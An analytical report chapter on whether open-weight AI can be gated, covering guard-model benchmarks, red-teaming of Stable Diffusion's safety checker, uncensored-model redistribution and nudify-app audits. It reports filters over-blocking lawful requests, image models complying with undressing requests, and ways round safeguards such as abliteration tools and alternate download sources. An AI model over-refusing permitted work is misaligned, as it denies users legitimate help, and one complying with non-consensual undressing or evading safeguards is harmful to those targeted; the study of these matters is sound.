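On 20 February 2026 the company behind ggml and llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, which promised the team "full autonomy and leadership on the technical directions" (*GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress*, 2026). According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), the project would stay open source and community-led, and Hugging Face would provide long-term resources. The two teams also planned to make new models work in llama.cpp with almost a single click and to build easier software for casual users. Willison notes that Ollama and LM Studio had done most of the packaging for such users, and he hopes the llama.cpp team will produce more high-quality open-source tools.

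Hugging Face, the largest hub, now employs the core team of llama.cpp, the main runtime, which could make a blocklist easier to run. Hugging Face knows which files it has deleted and could pass their fingerprints to llama.cpp, which would then refuse to load copies that people had downloaded earlier or received from friends. No hub could do that by itself. llama.cpp also downloads from Hugging Face by default, so removing a model there affects llama.cpp users immediately. But a user can point the program at another compatible site by changing one setting, and recompressed copies would not match the fingerprints.

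The closer tie to Hugging Face may matter more for new models. If most developers come to rely on the single-click route, a model that Hugging Face refused to handle would take more time and effort to add to llama.cpp. Uncensored versions would mostly be unaffected, because they usually share the architecture of an original that Hugging Face supports.

Nvidia may soon own both. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. Georgi Gerganov, who founded llama.cpp, said in a statement that a user copied to Hacker News that work on all hardware backends would continue as before. Some commenters there expected the promises to fade, and one predicted compulsory Nvidia accounts and extensive data collection. The US Justice Department is asking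 whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The deal had not closed by 4 December. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target, subject to regulatory approval.

If the deal goes through, a government that wanted a gate could approach one large company, Nvidia. Nvidia has far more to lose in a dispute with Washington than a small group of programmers does, and promises about hardware or technical direction would not necessarily stop it from complying with a court order. But it also has commercial reasons to resist, since people buy its cards to run local models. An order to Nvidia would bind only the company and its employees, so outside contributors could continue developing the last ungated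 version, with the 17 backends already written.

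## What tests show about guard models bundled with software

A guard model checks the words or images that go into and come out of another model, so unlike a gate in a runtime, it doesn't need to recognise which model is running. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes the usual design for text. The guard takes a prompt, and sometimes the response, compares the text with a list of hazards, and returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" along with any hazards it found. Meta's Llama Guard established this pattern in 2023.

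The program around the guard has to act on the guard's verdict, for example by refusing the prompt, hiding the answer or showing a warning. Checking the prompt avoids generating an answer that nobody will see. Checking the output can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless, but the user must either wait for the check or start reading unchecked text.

Ansari found that a separate filter can still work after retraining defeats a model's built-in safeguards, but a person who controls the machine can leave the filter out.

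Guard models reach users in three ways. A developer can publish one openly as an optional extra, as Meta does with Llama Guard. Open-source software can come with a filter that is on unless somebody changes the program. Or a company can build the filter into a closed operating system or app and decide which settings, if any, other people may change.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The best-known filter to come switched on in open code arrived with Stable Diffusion, an image model that the company Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did. After Stable Diffusion had made an image, another model, CLIP, turned the image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The checker compared this embedding with 17 stored ones, each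 representing an unwanted concept, by calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

Here x is the image's embedding and c is the concept's. The result is higher when the two lists of numbers point in a similar direction. Each concept had its own threshold, and the program blacked out any image whose score exceeded one of them. The checker also stored three "special care" concepts. If an image was close to any of these, the checker lowered the thresholds for all 17.

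The developers published the embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact wording of 15 concepts and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts stood for children. The checker had no concept for violence or gore, so it let through violent images, including those of children. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, and it missed some of the sexual images it was meant to catch.

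The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the unwanted concepts.

The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But hiding the words left app developers with no easy way to learn that the "safety" filter ignored violence. Rando and colleagues thought that carefully selecting the training images would probably prevent far more unsafe uses than any output filter.

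### How much current guards catch

Developers have since built more ambitious text guards. Google's ShieldGemma targets sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead applies a written policy that the user supplies. Llama Guard's original design let people replace the list of hazards, but *TRACE* (2026) lists its current versions as not supporting custom categories.

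The most useful comparison of these guards comes from *AprielGuard* (2025), whose developers tested them on 11 sets of examples alongside a guard of their own. For sets that contain only harmful examples, they report recall, the share of harmful examples that a guard flags. For mixed sets they report the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of flagged examples that really are harmful:

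F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows four of the 11 sets, with scores out of 100. HarmBench contains harmful prompts, Aya Red-teaming harmful prompts in eight languages, ToxicChat real queries to a public chatbot, and BeaverTails questions with answers.

| Guard | HarmBench (recall) | Aya Red-teaming (recall) | ToxicChat (F1) | BeaverTails (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
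| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 78 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96 | 62 | 48 | 69 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 90 | 44 | 43 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 99 | 70 | 70 | 81 |

Llama Guard 3 caught nearly everything in HarmBench but missed more than a third of the Aya prompts. On ToxicChat, the set closest to ordinary use, both versions of Llama Guard scored below 50. The newer and larger Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on nine of the 11 sets. Of the four guards in the table, gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest on eight sets. However, it comes without a policy, so its results partly depend on the one AprielGuard's developers wrote for it.

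A larger guard is not necessarily much better. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), ShieldGemma's average F1 score for recognising harmful responses is 62.3 with 9 billion parameters and 65.6 with 27 billion, while gpt-oss-safeguard's is 80.9. HaloGuard's prompt guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, yet its developers report an average F1 of 90.9 on seven test sets. Responses seem harder to classify than prompts. On one test set that labels both, HaloGuard scored 95.9 for prompts and 71.9 for responses.

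A guard model's measured performance depends at least as much on the test as on the guard. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which covers attacks and disguised text, the same guard missed between 27% and 51% of harmful examples, depending on the test set. The 8-billion-parameter version missed more, between 38% and 66%, but raised fewer false alarms.

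### False alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can be a serious nuisance in daily use, because most requests are harmless. HaloGuard's small prompt guard wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. If users send 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, the guard catches about 90 of the harmful ones but also flags about 426 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Roughly five out of six flagged prompts are then harmless. In the developers' tests, 91.8% of flagged prompts were harmful, because harmful prompts were much more common than in this example.

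Guards with the same recall can differ considerably in how many benign queries they block. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B both blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical ones, against 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's hosted moderation service blocked almost no benign queries but caught only 46% of the harmful ones. A nurse who had one in 16 legitimate questions blocked, as with Llama Guard, would have good reason to look for a program without the guard.

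### What a guard costs to run

A check takes very little time on a good graphics card. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) measured guards on an Nvidia H100, a card for data centres. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma took more than 57 milliseconds per input, while the smallest version of the paper's own guard took about 8 milliseconds and used one gigabyte of memory. *RealGuard* (2026) reports similar times of 29 milliseconds for a guard with 1 billion parameters and 68 milliseconds for one with 8 billion. At the speed in llama.cpp's own benchmark, a main model would generate about four tokens in 60 milliseconds, so few people would notice the wait. RealGuard needed at least 218 milliseconds more to explain its verdict.

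Home users don't have an H100, and many have no suitable graphics card. On an ordinary processor, guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds to run, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, which describes how to train smaller ones. Memory is also a problem. Llama Guard 3 8B is a retrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the same compression would reduce it to about five gigabytes, as much as the model it checks. A runtime maker that wanted a guard on every home computer would need a very small one, probably trained or selected for that purpose.

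### Filters around Apple's and Microsoft's models

Apple and Microsoft can spread the cost more easily because they design the filter, the model and the operating system together. Apple's devices include a language model with about 3 billion parameters that other companies' apps can use. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes separate guardrail models that intercept harmful prompts, with extra training for different languages. Apple's list of sensitive content has 6 categories and 58 subcategories. The company can also add individual terms, such as slurs, to a separate list for special handling.

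The filter checks both input and output. An engineer in Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that the input includes the app developer's instructions as well as the user's prompt. When the filter blocks something, the app receives an error and its developer decides what to show the user. Apple compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, because something harmful gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. It holds app developers responsible for adding their own layers.

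Microsoft takes a similar approach with Phi Silica, a small model that runs on certain Windows PCs. By default, Microsoft filters prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. App developers can adjust the filter for each category, but Microsoft doesn't offer the most permissive setting and always blocks content in the highest severity class. Apps also need special authorisation to use Phi Silica. When the model displays its answer as it writes, the filter runs more often and slows the model slightly.

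Neither company's documentation gives accuracy figures for these filters. Microsoft warns of possible over-blocking and has published no evaluation metrics for Phi Silica. For Apple's filter, the best public evidence is the complaints in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. One developer testing a camping assistant in 2025 reported that the filter rejected more than half of the prompts, including some about purifying water. Another found that a test version of the system would not name the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor, a fictional kingdom. The next test version answered both. The thread cannot show how common such errors were, because people who had no trouble were unlikely to post.

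An Apple employee apologised in the thread and pointed developers to a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news articles. That setting does not work for every app. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer described how iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's system, blocked the name of the snooker player Judd Trump. The permissive setting did not help because the app needed structured data instead of plain text.

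Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation says that the company updates the model through ordinary system updates. Apple can therefore improve the model on a very large number of devices, including those of people who never think about filters. No maintainer of an open-source runtime has comparable reach. But the filter covers only requests to Apple's own model. In the forum thread, the developer of an app for private journals was considering a downloaded model as a fallback for entries that Apple's filter rejected, such as one about a violent crime against a friend. Over-blocking could therefore push lawful users towards software that has no filter.

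### What developers chose on Hugging Face Spaces

Very few developers add a filter when they are free to choose. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face Spaces, free demonstrations that let visitors run a model in their browser. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation of whether Spaces helped people make intimate images of others without their consent. It included a code review, a test of image editors and a week-long experiment with real visitors.

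For the code review, the team collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June. A language model, GLM-5.2, searched the source code of those that produced images or video for any moderation. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on outputs, and none checked the user's prompt or image. Most of the few with a filter relied on Stable Diffusion's safety checker, whose gaps Rando and colleagues had described nearly four years earlier. The language model may have misclassified some Spaces, and the review excluded private ones.

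A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves refused, so the team tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, undisguised request to remove clothing. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

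The team then set up its own image-editing Spaces, which always returned an error message instead of an image, and recorded what visitors asked for. In a week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They classed 73% as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the visitor's picture, and 95% of those people were women. Minors were the targets of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50 in one week. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

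It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, though Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. Visitors who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again, so a few persistent people could account for many of the 1,081 requests, and the share of visitors who made sexual requests may be lower than the share of requests that were sexual. People whom Gemini or ChatGPT had already refused would also be more likely to turn to Hugging Face than people who wanted to remove a background. Even so, the experiment shows demand for undressing tools, including from people who target children.

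Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. Some critics argued that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because they run whatever code their authors upload. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) answered in August with a working prototype, described in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, that sends test pictures to Spaces and checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. The face check matters because sexual images of invented people, or of people who consent, can be legitimate. Of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces, 83% used a common framework that makes this automatic testing possible, and the prototype found several that could undress people.

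Hugging Face could use a system like this because Spaces run online, where it can test and remove them. For the same reason, the study is evidence about what developers publish, but not about what people do with image models offline. Offline users may well be different, since they need a suitable computer and some patience, while Space users need only a browser.

### Whom a default filter can help

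A default filter is most useful to people who don't want the material it blocks. Someone who asks an image model for a beach scene, for example, has no reason to switch off a filter that hides unwanted nudity. Even a mediocre filter helps these users, as long as it doesn't raise so many false alarms that people abandon the program. The filter also has to cover what users expect it to cover. An app developer who relied on Stable Diffusion's checker would have protected users from nudity but not from gore.

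A filter can help children when an adult controls the computer. A parent can choose a program with a filter and stop the child from installing another, and would probably tolerate more false alarms than adults would for their own use. A teenager with full control of a laptop could install a different program. A filter might also protect children from becoming targets of generated images. Some of the people who sent requests to AI Forensics' Spaces might have given up if the first few tools had refused, but the experiment did not measure how many would have kept looking. A default filter would probably do little to stop someone who deliberately installed an uncensored model to make such images.

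Firms have the best prospects because a firm can both want a filter and control the machines. The difficulty is getting a guard to follow the firm's own rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that could not have been in its training data. This test is stricter than most firms need. A guard that found only three of four broken rules would fail it, but a program could still use that result to block the conversation.

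A firm also knows what its staff normally ask, so it can test several guards on those requests before choosing one. A hospital comparing the two small guards from the medical study would find that they catch nearly the same share of harmful queries, but one wrongly blocks about 64 in every 1,000 clinical questions and the other about 13.

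## What measurements show about copying and repackaging

Most home users get compressed copies of models from redistributors. If a few redistributors produce most copies of uncensored models, a hub could restrict supply by acting against them, whatever runtime or guard model each user has installed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which 10a Labs published in September 2026, is the most detailed attempt to identify these redistributors.

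### How 10a Labs counted

Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific makers of uncensored models had published. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories, each a page with its own set of files. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as false positives. It labelled the rest as 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 malicious datasets. All dated from between January 2024 and early March 2026.

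Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, but a test by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how much this could matter. They used an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, to identify uncensored models from their descriptions, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 85% of cases. GPT-5 is more capable, but the descriptions are often incomplete, and no classifier can supply the missing information.

Garcia and colleagues report an average of 2.4 copies per original (8,164 copies of 3,471 originals). Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of 192 originals from a single producer, huihui-ai, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two. Some originals presumably have no copies, and Hugging Face could make each of these hard to get by deleting one repository.

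### Why redistributors look like a bottleneck

At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced the work of making one to a single command, and output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. Deleting one producer's models therefore barely changes the total.

Anyone can also compress a model, and at least 1,011 accounts had done so, but three of them made 52% of the copies. Garcia and colleagues call redistribution the ecosystem's narrowest point because action against a few redistributors would affect more of the available files than similar action against producers. One of the three accounts, RichardErkhov, claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so two of the three may not be independent of each other.

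The table shows their five largest redistributors. The last column gives each account's rank by downloads in the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

| Account | Compressed copies | Share of all copies | Rank by downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 1 |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 25 |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | 13 |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | 21 |
| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | 22 |

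Garcia and colleagues also argue that deleting an original achieves little because copies survive elsewhere. The same could be true of deleting a redistributor's account, if other accounts hold copies of the same models or can quickly make them. The 52% figure shows who did the compressing, but it is evidence of a bottleneck only if nobody else could easily take over.

### Repositories, models and downloads

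Triangle104 ranks much higher by repositories than by downloads, partly because it split models across several repositories. Its *Llama* collection had a separate repository for each compression level, usually six per model. At that rate, its 936 repositories would contain about 156 models. mradermacher's repositories, judging by their names, usually hold several levels each. Counting Triangle104 by model would lower the average from 2.4 copies per original to 2.1, the three accounts' share from 52% to 46%, and Triangle104's own share from 11% to 2%. Other accounts may split their files in the same way, so this is only a partial correction.

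Downloads are a better guide to use, and they are also concentrated. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of modified models from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads. Five accounts accounted for 60.6% of the downloads (the abstract wrongly says the top 5% of accounts), and mradermacher alone for 21.5%. But Hugging Face publishes no figures per user. Someone who rents a new machine may download the same file again, and a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

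It is also unclear how many of these downloads were compressed copies. Sokhansanj puts their share at 10.1% and concludes that people mostly use full-size models. That figure is almost certainly too low, because mradermacher, which mainly publishes compressed copies, alone had twice that share of downloads. A chart in the same paper shows 24.5 million downloads, or 57%, for GGUF files, the kind that llama.cpp loads. Sokhansanj treated a model as uncompressed if its name and tags gave no compression level, which probably explains the difference. The higher figure fits Garcia and colleagues' argument much better, since redistributors matter only if people use what they make.

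### What the copies will do

Compressing an uncensored model doesn't bring its refusals back. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful prompts to a sample of compressed uncensored models, which answered 68% of them without refusing. The models they were compressed from answered 72%.

Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for 5 unmodified ones. A copy by Triangle104, compressed to about five bits per weight, complied with 96%. But the results varied a lot, and one modified model complied with only 35%, less than an unmodified DeepSeek model at 41%. The selection favoured large, recent models of 14 billion parameters or more, while the most common size in the full collection was about 8 billion, so 74.1% is not an estimate for the typical download. Vague answers also counted as compliance, even if they would not have helped a criminal.

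For a broader count, Lin and colleagues built a knowledge graph, which links each model to its parent models and training datasets. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and the same number known to be censored, and it used the links to label the rest. For example, it could identify a model as uncensored if the maker said nothing about refusals but had trained it on a toxic dataset. The classifier labelled 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. In tests on models with known labels, it was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search.

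These 11,598 models include some that never had safety training to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has 20 million downloads. Many people who downloaded it surely wanted an ordinary starting point for their own work. Compressed copies made up 74.5% of the collection, or about three for each model that was not a compressed copy. Garcia and colleagues found a similar ratio, 2.4, using different methods and definitions, so the general picture of heavy copying is probably right.

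### The disappearance of Triangle104

After Garcia and colleagues finished collecting their data, Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but they don't describe searching for the files after the removal or say how many survived. They also don't say who removed the account. Hugging Face may have deleted it for breaking a rule, or its owner may have left, so the case isn't evidence that Hugging Face is willing to act.

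Many of the models probably survived, even if Triangle104's own files did not. On the page for one copy, *Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct-abliterated-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, Triangle104 named an original by huihui-ai as the source. Deleting Triangle104's account would not affect that original. The page also listed the copy as one of 11 compressed versions, though several of the others may have been Triangle104's own. Copies on users' computers would survive too, but there may be few, since this one was downloaded only eight times in the previous month.

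A proper test would look for each of the roughly 156 models on Hugging Face and elsewhere, before and after the removal. Lin and colleagues did part of this for their own collection. They searched five other hubs for the same authors and model names and found 33% of the models on at least one, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. The other two thirds had no copy under the same name on any of the five. Garcia and colleagues searched none of these hubs. Reposting after a removal is better documented for image models. Users moved more than 5,000 models banned by Civitai to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

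### Who could take over the copying

Triangle104 would be easy to replace. The account made its Qwen copy with GGUF-my-repo, a public Hugging Face tool that compresses models. Anyone could run it on the same original and get an equivalent file. Hugging Face could stop the tool from accepting certain originals, but people could still download the full-size model and compress it on their own machines with llama.cpp. That takes more disk space and time, which would put off casual users.

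mradermacher would be harder to replace. The account takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far, and has automated much of the work. In *To request a quant*, a thread opened by YOYO-AI, somebody who helps run the operation reported that its central scheduler had stopped responding and that the machines had run out of work. A volunteer with one computer could not match that capacity. The person behind another request page, *Model Requests*, accepts models of up to 12 billion parameters, citing limits of hardware and time, and sends people with larger ones to mradermacher. *EXL3 Quantization Requests*, which serves a different format, warns that it cannot fulfil every request.

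If mradermacher disappeared, other people would therefore probably copy the popular small models within days, while large or obscure ones might have no compressed copy for much longer. A partial precedent is TheBloke, an account that once made many of the most popular compressed models. It had become less active but still ranked second by downloads in Sokhansanj's data. It is not among Garcia and colleagues' five largest redistributors, so others evidently took over. A sudden deletion would be more disruptive, because TheBloke's old files stayed online and the others had time to build up their own operations.

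### Ollama's registry

Garcia and colleagues also studied 1,643 GitHub applications that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powers 30% of the applications. Garcia and colleagues attribute this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's registry, which lets developers add it with a single command.

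They also cite timing as evidence that easy access drives new applications more than the number of models does. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's registry matured and some months before Heretic increased the supply of models. Their explanation is plausible, but coding assistants also improved quickly in 2025 and made every kind of application easier to write. Documentation that mentions Ollama may also refer only to the runtime, which can load files from elsewhere, so the 43% figure probably overstates dependence on the registry.

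If Ollama removed Dolphin from the registry, new installations of many of these 499 applications would fail until somebody changed the model's address, which is a small job. Triangle104's page for the Qwen copy gave one command that made llama.cpp fetch the file from Hugging Face and run it. LocalAI, another runtime, has its own gallery with one-command installation. Ollama's licence also lets anyone publish a version that uses a different registry.

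Most of the applications have few users. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of seven each. The 109 that use huihui-ai's models account for 37% of the stars, so removing Dolphin would leave many of the better-known projects unaffected.

Garcia and colleagues classed 25% of applications as explicitly malicious, but this figure is also uncertain. Two security professionals read 1,045 repositories for Lin and colleagues and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They classed 14 of these, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 offered role-play or stories that Lin and colleagues labelled "not safe for work", including an imitation of Hitler, whereas Garcia and colleagues also counted tools for hacking and fraud. Different samples and definitions may explain some of the gap.

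### How much leverage concentration gives

If Hugging Face removed mradermacher, use would fall by about 3% (0.5 × 0.215 × 0.3). This assumes that the account's 21.5% of downloads is a fair measure of how many people rely on it and, as in the earlier illustration, that half of users already have a copy and 70% of the rest switch. If nobody switched, use would fall by 11%. Using the account's 36% share of copies instead gives 5% and 18%. These figures are small because the account provides only about a third of the supply, even though that is a large share for one account.

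Deleting these accounts would also take copies away from people who use ordinary models. Triangle104's collection included Meta's unaltered Llama models, a European multilingual model and one for mathematics. Garcia and colleagues estimate that 80% of mradermacher's output is uncensored, but their method is doubtful because it gives 6% for RichardErkhov, whose 364 uncensored copies would be only 1.4% of the account's more than 26,000 models. If they have overestimated mradermacher's share in the same way, deleting the account would harm lawful users far more than expected from the 80% estimate.

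Concentration is more useful for detection, because a hub that followed three accounts could see about half of the new compressed copies soon after they appeared. It could then delete individual files instead of whole accounts. The makers currently do little to hide the copies, and Triangle104 even kept some in a collection called "Uncensored". Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models as not suitable for all audiences, so it could find many more than it does. Redistributors would probably respond to deletions by choosing less obvious names, but this would at least make the models harder for newcomers to find.

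Ollama could also affect newcomers by choosing which models they can install with a short command from a tutorial. Someone who wanted a chatbot and picked Dolphin because it was in the catalogue might accept whatever Ollama offered instead. A developer who chose Dolphin because it doesn't refuse would only have to change one line to keep using it.

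## What audits found in app stores and search engines

Ollama chooses which models a newcomer can install with one command, but it cannot control what else runs on the computer. Apple and Google have more power over phones, because they review the apps in their stores and can remove them. The best evidence of how they use this power concerns "nudify" apps, which use AI to make people in photographs appear naked. The Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit research group, audited both stores three times in 2026.

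### The three audits

For its January report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results and dozens of apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. Using only pictures of AI-generated women, it asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman, and asked face-swap apps to put her face on a naked body.

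Auditors found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women or put them in bikinis or other minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million on them. These figures cover all uses of the apps, so they do not show how often anyone undressed a real person. One of the apps, with more than 10 million downloads, lets people try on outfits, and its developer said it was never meant to produce nudes. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so they earned at most about $35 million from these apps.

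The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, examined how easily an ordinary user would come across these apps, which the January audit did not show. Using new accounts, the researchers tested the top ten results, including advertisements, for seven search terms: "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW" (not safe for work). Of the 46 apps that Apple's store returned, 18 could undress women or show them in minimal clothing, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play.

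Both stores also promoted such apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for one. Google Play showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic, in searches for "adult AI" and "AI NSFW". When the researchers typed "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw". They found nine nudify apps by following Apple's suggestions and two by following Google's.

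The third audit, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), came out in October. The researchers set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and tested the first 15 results for 14 search terms. The accounts could access 135 nudify apps in total.

| Audit | Search terms | Apple apps | Google apps | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
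| January | "Nudify", "undress" and similar, plus CNBC's list | 47 | 55 | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 7 | 18 | 20 | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 14 | 135 across both stores | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The table does not measure growth between January and October, because the researchers chose the apps differently each time. The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which would bring up popular general-purpose apps. Revenue per download was about 71 cents in October and 17 cents in January, another sign that the two groups of apps were very different.

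The January and April counts also include apps that would show a woman in a bikini but not naked. One developer, Kindroid, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content by any standard definition. But a narrower test, of whether apps would make nude images of people without their consent, had even worse results. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown succeeded with 109 of 155 face-swap apps from the two stores, or 70%, and that another 16 refused only some attempts.

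### How many apps the stores removed

Apple told CNBC in January that it had removed 28 of the apps. The Tech Transparency Project at first counted 24 removals, according to Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI 'Nudify' Apps*, and Apple later restored two apps whose developers had changed them. The group's updated report gives 27. The counts probably differ because people checked at different times while Apple was removing and restoring apps. By these counts, Apple removed 51% to 60% of the 47 apps. Google removed 31 of the 55 in its store within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several.

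Apple gave more detail in April. It removed 15 apps, gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix them, and found no violation in seven, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. That makes 28 apps, ten more than the 18 in the audit's main count. The nine apps the researchers reached through search suggestions would account for most of the difference. Google removed seven apps and said it was still investigating.

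Legal pressure led to further removals. In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several nudify apps, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026).

In these cases the companies acted after somebody else had found the apps. Apple says it has also rejected and removed many nudify apps on its own initiative. An audit of apps on sale cannot test this claim, because it misses every app that Apple rejected. The audits show that many apps got through review, but not how many would be available without it.

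Some developers changed their apps instead of losing them. In January, DreamFace and Collart made videos of a clothed woman undressing, and RemakeFace put a woman's face on a topless body. When the researchers retested the apps for the April report, none produced nudity, though all three still showed a woman in a bikini. Counting only removals therefore understates the first audit's effect.

### Most of these apps depend on a server

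The January and April reports do not record where each app ran its AI, but most of the apps probably sent users' pictures to a server. Many charge for credits or limit free videos per day, which makes sense if every video costs the operator money. One app, Uncensored AI, warned users that the AI company xAI might process their uploads, and its developer confirmed that it used xAI's Grok model. Some simple face-swap apps may run on the phone itself, which researchers could check by testing them with the phone in flight mode.

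When an app's model runs on a server, the operator can still control it after users install the app. The developer of Uncensored AI said it had tightened its image moderation settings after the researchers reported the problem. xAI could presumably have cut the app off entirely. If the app had run an open-weight model on the phone, neither company could have changed what an installed copy did without an update.

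Removal from a store has less effect on existing users. In the October audit, apps that Apple and Google had removed still worked on the test phones. Like a hub's deletion of a model, a store's removal of an app stops new downloads but leaves existing copies in place. However, a nudify app that relies on a remote server will stop working if the operator, its host or its AI supplier switches the service off.

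An app may still use an open-weight model, since its operator can run one on its own server. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on laws against child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, cites a study that found that people disproportionately use open-weight video generators for explicit content. But a customer who pays for an app is using a hosted service, whichever model it runs. The audits are good evidence of how well Apple and Google enforce their rules, but they barely help us judge whether either company could control models that run offline.

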